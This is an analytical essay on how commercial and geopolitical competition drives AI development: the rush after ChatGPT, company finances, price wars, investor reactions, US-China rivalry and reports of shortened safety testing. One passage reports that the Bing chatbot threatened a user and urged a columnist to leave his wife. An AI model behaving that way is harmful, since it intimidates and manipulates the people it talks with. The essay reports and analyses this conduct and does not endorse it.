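After ChatGPT appeared, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google was losing its competitive edge. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that Google ran much more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report carried by Slashdot. Google also had a financial reason for caution, because it earned most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and a chatbot that gave a single answer would leave less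 room for them. Its restraint probably reflected concern about both harm and profits, so this is not a pure case of competition overriding safety.

OpenAI was in a hurry too. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot quickly, partly because they worried that other companies would do so first. Staff released ChatGPT thirteen days later. Anthropic already had a chatbot, Claude, but was holding it back.

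### Code red

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to work on AI products, according to a New York Times report summarised in 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. Google instructed one AI team in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023) reported. Chief executive Sundar Pichai asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review its AI strategy. Quartz reports that Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, and quotes the manager Sissie Hsiao as saying the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

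Google announced the competitor, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It ran on a "much smaller" version of LaMDA, according to a magazine feature reposted by Pollack Media. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell. Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT. A month later Alphabet merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which it had run separately for nine years. Pichai said the merger would significantly speed up the company's progress.

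Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft had seen an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, in the summer of 2022, so it hadn't needed ChatGPT's success to get started. But it did want Google to react. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "the race starts today", and told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Microsoft had a small share of the search market, so it had far less to lose than Google if chatbots made search less profitable.

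Within days the Bing chatbot had threatened one user and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. It raised the limit to six after four days, and to 30 by June. This restraint was short-lived, but Microsoft had also been adjusting the chatbot, so longer conversations may have become safer.

### How customers pay for the next model

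A popular product can fund its own successor through reinforcing feedback. Users bring in revenue, and the prospect of more revenue draws investors. The company spends the money on computing power, some of which serves existing customers and some of which trains the next model. If that model is better, it attracts more users, and the cycle repeats with more money.

Anthropic's revenue only recently overtook its spending on computing and infrastructure. In the first half of 2025 it spent $2.33 billion and had revenue of $1.16 billion, so investors had to cover the difference. A year later it spent $8.95 billion and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its spending per dollar of revenue had fallen from about $2 to 55 cents. The spending covers both serving customers and training, so these figures don't show how much went into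 the next model.

Companies also have to order computing power long before they know what they will sell. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It has committed to spending about $895 billion over many years, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. A company with such bills has a reason to keep improving its products whatever its rivals do. Yet Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so one slow year would not ruin it.

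OpenAI has looked for other income. In February 2026 it started showing advertisements in ChatGPT, although Sam Altman had once called advertising an undesirable last resort, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

A company with no competitors could run the same loop. The loop becomes part of a race only if customers leave slower companies for faster ones.

### Short leads and cheap substitutes

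Most leading models are soon overtaken. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the leading model has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, and a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own leading model.

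The leads may have become smaller as well as shorter. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the best model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26 per cent to 6, the market for AI models is closer to a commodity market than to a winner-takes-all one. If so, it lacks the all-or-nothing prize that made caution so hard to sustain in the model by Han and colleagues, and developers should lose much less by being a few weeks late.

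Customers can switch easily, often by changing a few lines of software. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. By October OpenAI was gaining ground again, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026). One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". So far, though, Anthropic's existing customers have spent much more instead of leaving. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were together paying it about nine times as much. Some of them may also have been spending more with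 OpenAI.

Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* argues that cheap Chinese open-weight models are good enough for most tasks and that almost no one has any use for the expensive frontier models. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's sales of $17 billion in one quarter, although slower growth would be an early sign of the problem Truthdig describes.

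All of this makes it harder for any one company to pull away from the rest, which is balancing feedback on the gap between them. It does not slow the group down, and may speed it up. If a developer tested a finished model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and open-weight models were four months behind, they would match it two months before it went on sale. The developer would lose less by waiting if the makers of open-weight models relied on copying released models, because they would have to wait too.

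### The price war of 2026

The columnist 研外之意 describes in *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* how four companies changed their prices within about ten days in the summer of 2026. Anthropic launched a model at a temporary discount, and a little over a week later xAI, OpenAI and Meta released competing models within 48 hours of each other. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September. Nobody can develop a model in a few hours, so both must already have been nearly ready. The timing is evidence that companies may schedule releases to answer a rival, but not that either company's research had sped up.

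Price cuts can reduce the revenue that pays for the next model. According to Anthropic's filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent instead of 47. Growth had been 144 per cent in the previous quarter, so price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives more weight to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practical use compared with those of OpenAI and others. If he is right, falling behind slowed Anthropic's growth within a single quarter, though the company was still growing very quickly.

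Anthropic's third-quarter figures come from its share prospectus and are unaudited. OpenAI's come from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw and Jin describes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI (press report) | Anthropic (company filing) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | About 50% | 47% |
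| Operating loss | $10.9 billion, before pay in shares | $0.57 billion, after pay in shares |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of its cloud sales.

The two operating losses add up to about $11.5 billion, but the companies calculated them differently. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* reports that OpenAI also paid employees $2.6 billion in shares, which would bring the combined loss to about $14 billion. Excluding pay in shares for both companies, and a large charge for Anthropic's charitable donations, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion and the combined loss was about $8.4 billion. OpenAI accounts for nearly all of the loss in the first two calculations, and in the third only OpenAI lost money.

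OpenAI cut its prices to win business customers while spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue, so investors are paying for part of the price war. But prices can also fall because costs do. The same Chinese columnist cites a report that OpenAI had found a way to halve the cost of running its models, and even a monopolist might pass on some of that saving to sell more.

### Did competition shorten safety testing?

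Google is one of the earliest cases. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tried Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar" and worried about dangerous advice on scuba diving. Jen Gennai, who led responsible innovation at the company, overruled an assessment by members of her team that Bard was not ready. She told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Later that year The Information reported that legal reviews of new features, which are separate from tests of what a model can do, could start and end in a day, and that a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week.

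In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without asking the board it had set up with OpenAI to approve risky releases. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it after The New York Times published the claim in 2024. Google had not announced a competing chatbot when the test took place, so its response cannot have caused Microsoft's haste.

OpenAI said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and that the company planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual conference. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that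 some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said that automation had made its later tests more efficient.

OpenAI has also delayed products. In June 2024 it postponed a new voice feature by a month, partly to improve how the model detected and refused certain content. In July 2025 it put off an open-weight model to run more safety tests, because nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. Both delays were much shorter than the time OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.

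Outsiders can't tell how much companies have cut testing, partly because they don't know how long any company would have tested its models without rivals. A developer may test early versions of a model for months before the final one exists, and automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. Employees who are unhappy with the process are probably more likely to talk to reporters. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before it published a safety report, which left outsiders unable to check what tests it had run.

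Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every plausible risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that models have arrived too quickly. Mowshowitz suspects that the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety.

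### Rivalry, demand or cheaper technology?

The timing of Bard is hard to explain without ChatGPT. Google used a model it already had, so it was not waiting for a technical advance, and it named ChatGPT in its own memo as the product it was responding to. But ChatGPT also showed Google that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, which Google could not have known in 2021. A company can learn this from a competitor without fearing it, as Cockburn and Henderson suggested of drug firms. Google evidently felt fear as well, since companies do not usually declare an emergency with a 100-day deadline just because they have learned of a promising market.

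An immediate effect on capability is harder to find. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. No model beat GPT-4 for about a year after its release, despite the emergency at Google. Rivals may have needed that long to raise money, obtain chips and train larger models. If so, ChatGPT's main effect on capability came later and is hard to separate from everything else that had changed by then.

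OpenAI expected its releases to speed up its rivals. Before launching GPT-4, it asked expert forecasters how the launch would affect the pace of the field. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months and announcing it more quietly would both reduce the acceleration. OpenAI published this prediction, which nobody can now test, in the safety report that accompanied the model.

By 2026 demand was also pushing companies to expand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In the third quarter Anthropic's customers wanted more than its computers could handle, so it bought $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice. A company in that position would expand even without rivals, although it would have less reason to rush out its next model. Rivalry therefore seems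 to better explain when companies release models and how they price them, while demand seems to better explain how much computing power they buy. Falling costs make all of this easier. This division between rivalry and demand is a judgement based on a few episodes, and nobody has measured it.

Google's late start did less lasting damage than the company feared in 2022. In May 2026 Google said that 900 million people regularly used Gemini, Bard's successor, more than twice as many as a year earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, 2026). Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did well in tests, and OpenAI released a new model less than two weeks later.

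Google could recover from a late start because it had advertising revenue and could add Gemini to products that billions of people already used. Anthropic had neither advantage and kept Claude from the public for most of a year, but it still overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. Both companies recovered by moving quickly later, so they are evidence that a developer can survive a delay, but not that it can keep moving slowly.

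## How stock markets reward speed and restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic lack Google's advertising profits and depend heavily on outside investors. Stock markets help sustain the race if investors punish a developer for slowing down while its rivals carry on, but they hold it back if investors punish developers for spending too much.

### From share price to speed

A company's share price determines how much of itself it must sell to raise a given sum. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $20 billion by selling a stake of about 2 per cent. If its value halves, it must sell about 4 per cent to raise the same amount. Lenders usually want higher interest after such a fall too, because shareholders have less to lose before lenders start losing money.

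The share price also affects a company's staff and executives. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, so a fall in the price cuts their pay, and a rival whose shares are rising can hire researchers away. Executives usually hold many shares. At most listed companies, dissatisfied shareholders can eventually replace the board, and the board can replace the chief executive.

Shareholders would struggle to replace the leaders of several frontier developers. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which weakens their personal financial incentive. Google's founders and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also have voting control of their companies. A falling share price would still make it more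 expensive for all three companies to raise money and harder for them to keep staff.

### Contracts that assume growth

Long contracts for computing power can make slowing down expensive, whatever the share price does. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) breaks down the $895 billion that Anthropic had committed by early November, a total that Mint later put at $900.9 billion. About $448 billion of it falls due by the end of 2030, which works out at about $116 billion a year from October 2027. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would owe nearly $50 billion a year more than it earned, before paying any wages. Its cash could cover that gap for a few years, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's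 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments, because about $214 billion of the $895 billion depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or comes with rights to cancel. But its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, worth a combined $276 billion or more, require payment whether or not it uses the computers.

One financing deal penalises slow growth directly. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in notes to the chip supplier Broadcom to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The interest rate is 9 per cent, but rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would cost about $1.7 billion a year.

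These contracts make slow sales expensive, but a pause in training need not be. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs all its computers as one shared pool, and customers have wanted more capacity than it could supply, so during a pause it could sell them capacity it had meant to use for training. The larger cost would come later, if customers left for a rival's newer model, so a six-week pause would be much easier to afford than a year-long one.

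OpenAI has published no comparable list. In late 2025 reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο* put its recent infrastructure deals with Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and others at a reported $1 trillion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% on Report of Delayed SEC Filing*. That was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's target. OpenAI seems closer than Anthropic to the point where its bills outgrow its sales.

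### Towards a trillion dollars a year

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build most of the data centres. Their capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Year | Combined capital spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | Implied by Fitzgerald's comparison with the third quarter of 2026 |
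| 2025 | Over $380 billion | Company forecasts in October 2025 |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts in October 2026 |
| 2027 | About $1 trillion or more | Outside estimates |

The totals are only roughly comparable, because the companies treat leases and financial years differently. For 2027, they say spending will "accelerate", "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more", but they have given no combined figure. Fitzgerald expects spending of about $1 trillion unless developers seriously slow down. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion, which would leave the companies about $163 billion short of cash.

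These companies used to pay for such projects easily from their profits. In the year to September 2026, their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Together with Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. As they borrow more, investors' opinions have more effect on what they can build.

### Alphabet in 2023 and Nvidia in 2025

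On 8 February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 per cent, a loss of about $100 billion, after Reuters pointed out a mistake in Google's advertisement for Bard. The mistake was a sign of haste, although the fall might look like a punishment for being slow with AI. Google had also given a presentation that day with few details about its plans, one day after Microsoft showed its new Bing. Some investors feared that chatbots would reduce search advertising no matter who built them. The shares recovered in about two months. Google could have concluded that it should test more carefully or catch up faster, and it opened Bard to the public six weeks after the fall.

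On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17 per cent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a one-day record. Investors were reacting to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which suggested that developers might need fewer chips, although DeepSeek had released it a week earlier. Nvidia's share price had also risen so far that many shareholders may have been ready to sell at the first bad news. The shares rose about 9 per cent the next day.

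A supplier's shares can fall on news that helps its customers. If a new method lets a developer do with $5 billion of chips what used to take $10 billion, the developer saves $5 billion that the supplier would have received. Shares in Meta, which buys huge quantities of chips, rose about 2 per cent on the day Nvidia's fell. Within two weeks of the shock, Alphabet and Amazon still announced that they would spend much more in 2025 than in 2024.

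### The calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026, and AI shares fell around the world on Monday. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6 per cent and ASML, which makes chip-making equipment, fell more than 5 per cent. Midway through the American trading day, Micron was down about 7 per cent and Nvidia more than 3 per cent, while Amazon had fallen only slightly.

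This is the easiest of the five events to interpret, because the news came out while the markets were closed and the effects differed between companies. Shares in chip suppliers, which would sell less in a slowdown, fell much further than shares in Amazon, which buys from them. Investors evidently thought that developers might buy fewer chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have listed shares, so there was no direct measure of how investors thought a slowdown would affect them. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10 per cent, which might reflect a lower value for OpenAI or worries about SoftBank's other AI investments. Some investors may also have been reacting to the dangers Amodei described, which could lead to lawsuits and stricter rules, rather than to his proposal.

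### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares, issued at $83, began trading on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) gives a higher total that includes a private sale of shares and extra shares sold by the banks. The price rose by as much as 39 per cent on the first day and closed up 17 per cent. The next day it fell 9 per cent, while the Nasdaq fell 5.3 per cent and Nvidia 14 per cent.

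Such a large listing can push down other shares because buyers may have to sell something to pay for it. *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* (Weinberg) quotes a strategist who thought that the largest offering in history, coming late in the boom, could mark the boom's peak. But the slide had started much earlier, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5 per cent since 6 October (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

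Investors had other reasons to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November, raising doubts about whether the company would keep helping to finance its customers. Dina adds that Democratic gains in the midterm elections could make data centres harder to approve, and that Apple was planning its own AI agent. AI shares rallied on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang, but CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reports that they fell again the next day. None of this news was about how fast developers were working. The sell-off is evidence that investors were worried about the boom's cost and financing, but not that they wanted Anthropic to speed up.

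### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent in early trading. They closed up 15.9 per cent.

The rise had several possible causes. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global index at the close that day, so funds that track the index had to buy. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also mentions new recommendations from several banks and bargain-hunting after the shares had fallen below their issue price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investor page, adds reports of a coming encryption announcement and speculation about strong November revenue. The shares had already risen about 11 per cent on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs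 as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

The rise makes it less likely that investors thought the delay would be very costly. If they had expected it to cost a tenth of the company's value, the other news would have had to raise the share price by almost 30 per cent to produce the same close. But Amodei also called for laws that would slow every frontier developer, so investors may have been welcoming limits on Anthropic's rivals rather than rewarding restraint for its own sake.

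### Why one day proves little

A share price reacts to how news differs from investors' expectations, which outsiders can't see. If investors had feared a six-month delay, a six-week delay would be good news.

Economists try to isolate the effect of news on a share price with event studies. They subtract the movement of the whole market from that of the share, then check whether the remainder is larger than the share's usual daily changes. This method doesn't work well for Anthropic's delay, because the shares had traded for only six days and had moved by 9 per cent or more on at least three of them.

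It helps to combine many events, as Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi do in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which examines American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Since investors who expect faster economic growth usually demand higher yields, Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall as a sign of lower expected growth, or of less belief in extreme outcomes such as extinction or a world of plenty. Their study covers the whole economy, so it cannot show how investors value individual developers. Nobody can yet combine safety delays in the same way, because listed developers have announced so few.

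### Speed, profit or size?

Quarterly results are better evidence, because companies repeatedly announce new spending plans in them. In April 2026 Alphabet and Meta both raised their plans on the same evening. Alphabet's shares rose more than 6 per cent, while Meta's fell more than 5 per cent at first and later about 10 per cent. City AM's *Big Tech results* attributes the difference to Alphabet's cloud business, which was already making money from AI, and Meta had no such business. Alphabet's shares had also risen in October 2025, when Meta's fell 11 per cent. If investors simply rewarded speed, both companies' shares should have risen.

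Later in 2026, strong cloud growth was no longer enough to satisfy investors. In July, Alphabet reported the largest quarterly profit in its history and raised its spending plan by $15 billion, and its shares fell more than 7 per cent, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. In October, the shares fell almost 13 per cent in their worst trading day ever, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its profits missed forecasts and growth in its search business had slowed. The day before that fall, Microsoft had reported strong cloud growth and less spending than analysts expected, and its shares rose about 4 per cent in late trading. Some of the lower spending was due to late deliveries rather than a decision to spend less.

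Companies with a higher market value attract some automatic buying, because index funds generally hold more of their stock. JPMorgan expected index funds to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company joined the Nasdaq 100 in December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). But this buying does not reliably lift the share price. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the same index, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

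Expected profit explains these moves better than speed or size, though profit can depend on speed. In early December investors learned that OpenAI was missing its revenue target, reportedly because of a weak start for its newest model and competition from Anthropic. On 4 December Anthropic rose 4.1 per cent, while CoreWeave and Oracle, which supply OpenAI with computing, fell 12.2 and 9.4 per cent, according to *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026). Investors evidently expected one developer to gain customers from the other's weakness, as a race requires. They seem to reward a developer for having a better product than its rivals, but to have become less willing to back spending that might produce one.

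### Is slowing down good business?

Some people think pacing would suit the developers. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a hugely expensive race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

A simple example shows how this view could be right. Suppose each new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month until its successor replaces it. A developer that replaces its model every six months makes $4 billion a year. If all developers agree to wait nine months, each makes almost $11 billion a year, as long as customers keep paying the same. The gain depends on all of them waiting, because a developer that waited alone would lose customers.

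Amodei described the opposite pressure in an earlier interview, saying that if he proposed even a slight slowdown, he would have "many trillions of dollars of capital" lined up against him. The two views are compatible because they concern different companies. Developers might profit from a joint slowdown, but the companies that sell them chips and data centres would lose orders. Shares in many of these suppliers fell on 14 September.

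Some of these suppliers also own shares in developers or guarantee their debts. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying for certain leased equipment, so it has reason to want Anthropic to stay solvent as well as keep buying.

Within weeks of going public, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals, although Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus that it would not slow its AI development unilaterally. The money it had just raised probably made the delay easier.

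### A slowdown without an agreement

The acceleration could also end if investors stop funding it. Weinberg reports that OpenAI and other start-ups may now find it harder to list their shares, and that established companies may struggle to borrow. In the summer of 2026, the credit-rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk, the riskier class of debt. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, the highest junk rating.

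Trouble at one developer could spread through the same contracts and loans that paid for the boom. If OpenAI could not pay for the computers it had ordered, Oracle and CoreWeave would find it harder to repay their own debts. Lenders would then charge other borrowers more, and orders for chips would fall. Guarantees like Broadcom's protect individual lenders, but Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns in UA.News that they may concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

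A squeeze might not last, however. Existing data centres would keep running, and Alphabet expects its servers to remain useful for about six years. Weak demand would also make new chips cheaper, so the surviving developers could buy more computing power for the same money, which would help the pace of development recover.

The companies with the most cash would survive. Anthropic's savings in September and the proceeds of its listing total almost $250 billion, so it could keep training while others cut back. In Armstrong's model, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. The developers behind the leader might take fewer, since a company running out of money may cut safety work before anything that customers pay for.

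The four largest spenders set out their plans in October, before the November sell-off, so those plans do not show whether the sell-off changed their minds.

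## The United States and China: political reasons to go faster

Governments can keep developers accelerating even when investors grow cautious. Officials who fear that a rival country will take the lead may give their own companies money, contracts and lighter rules. The companies then have more influence, and can point to the same rival when they ask for more help. If that help also makes the rival speed up, officials have more reason to fear falling behind and to help their companies again.

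### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost about $6 million, far less than its American competitors were spending. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell sharply and Trump called R1 a wake-up call. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes US policy swinging within a week from "extreme confidence" to "creeping self-doubt".

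Much of the policy that looks like a response to the panic of 27 January came before it. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on the day R1 came out. The next day he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Two days later he ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan.

DeepSeek was more useful to companies that wanted to influence the plan. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that R1 showed how narrow America's lead had become, and asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted material. In July the administration published the plan, titled "Winning the Race", promising faster permits for data centres and telling federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. That month the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts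 worth up to $200 million each. The administration wanted lighter rules anyway, so nobody can tell how much of this help was a response to China.

### No lead feels large enough

In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought the United States was "maybe three to six months ahead" of China, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He has also put the lead at six to nine months, and concluded that "every month counts". NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, Sacks again argued that America must not let excessive regulation slow it down. K3 ranked third in the world on one index that month, but Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that it was ninth by mid-September.

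In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer. She thinks Americans overrate several Chinese advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, despite worries about Chinese researchers going home. Some forecasts were also too alarming. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but it did not.

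If Qian is right, American fear is less a reaction to China's strength than what Richardson called a grievance, which persists even when the rival weakens. That fear would keep the United States moving fast, and even a real Chinese slowdown might do little to change its pace.

Trump answered the September 2026 calls for a slowdown by citing America's lead over China. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

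### Holding the rival back

The United States can slow China down as well as speed up its own development, whereas in Richardson's equations a country can respond to its rival only by changing its own arms. It has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022, and of the fast memory those chips need since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

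The gap in what developers can use is smaller, at roughly 16 to 1, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Renting is the largest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

The controls have alternately tightened and loosened. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In January 2026 it approved sales of the more powerful H200. Then on 16 November it restricted remote access to advanced chips, over China's objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

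Companies use fear of China to argue both for tighter export controls and for selling China more chips, so this fear doesn't determine which policy a government chooses. Anthropic favours tighter controls in a post about how AI competition might look in 2028. Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned that China was "nanoseconds behind" and wanted to sell it more chips so that Chinese developers would keep using American technology. Each company would benefit from the policy it proposes.

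The export controls could act as balancing feedback if a weaker China made Americans less afraid. But they also give China a reason to build its own chips. And while American customers want more chips than they can get, they receive most of the chips Nvidia can't sell to China, which slightly speeds up American AI development.

### Are the two countries running the same race?

China's government has put much of its effort into spreading AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the word "race" oversimplifies the two countries' goals. It describes an American industry that relies on private investment and leads in large models and software, and a Chinese industry that follows state planning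 and leads in AI for machines in the physical world.

Beijing's response to the H200 chip is better evidence of its priorities than any plan. When the United States offered to sell the chip, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off, to protect the country's own chip industry. A government that wanted the most capable model as soon as possible would have let them buy all they could.

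There is also evidence that China wants to lead. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wants to build AGI, and Chinese companies usually release equivalents of new American models within four to six months, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. *The Imitation Trap* also cites a source familiar with DeepSeek, who said that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars. China's emphasis on adopting AI may also partly result from its chip shortage, since a country that can't train the largest models has good reason to make the most of smaller ones.

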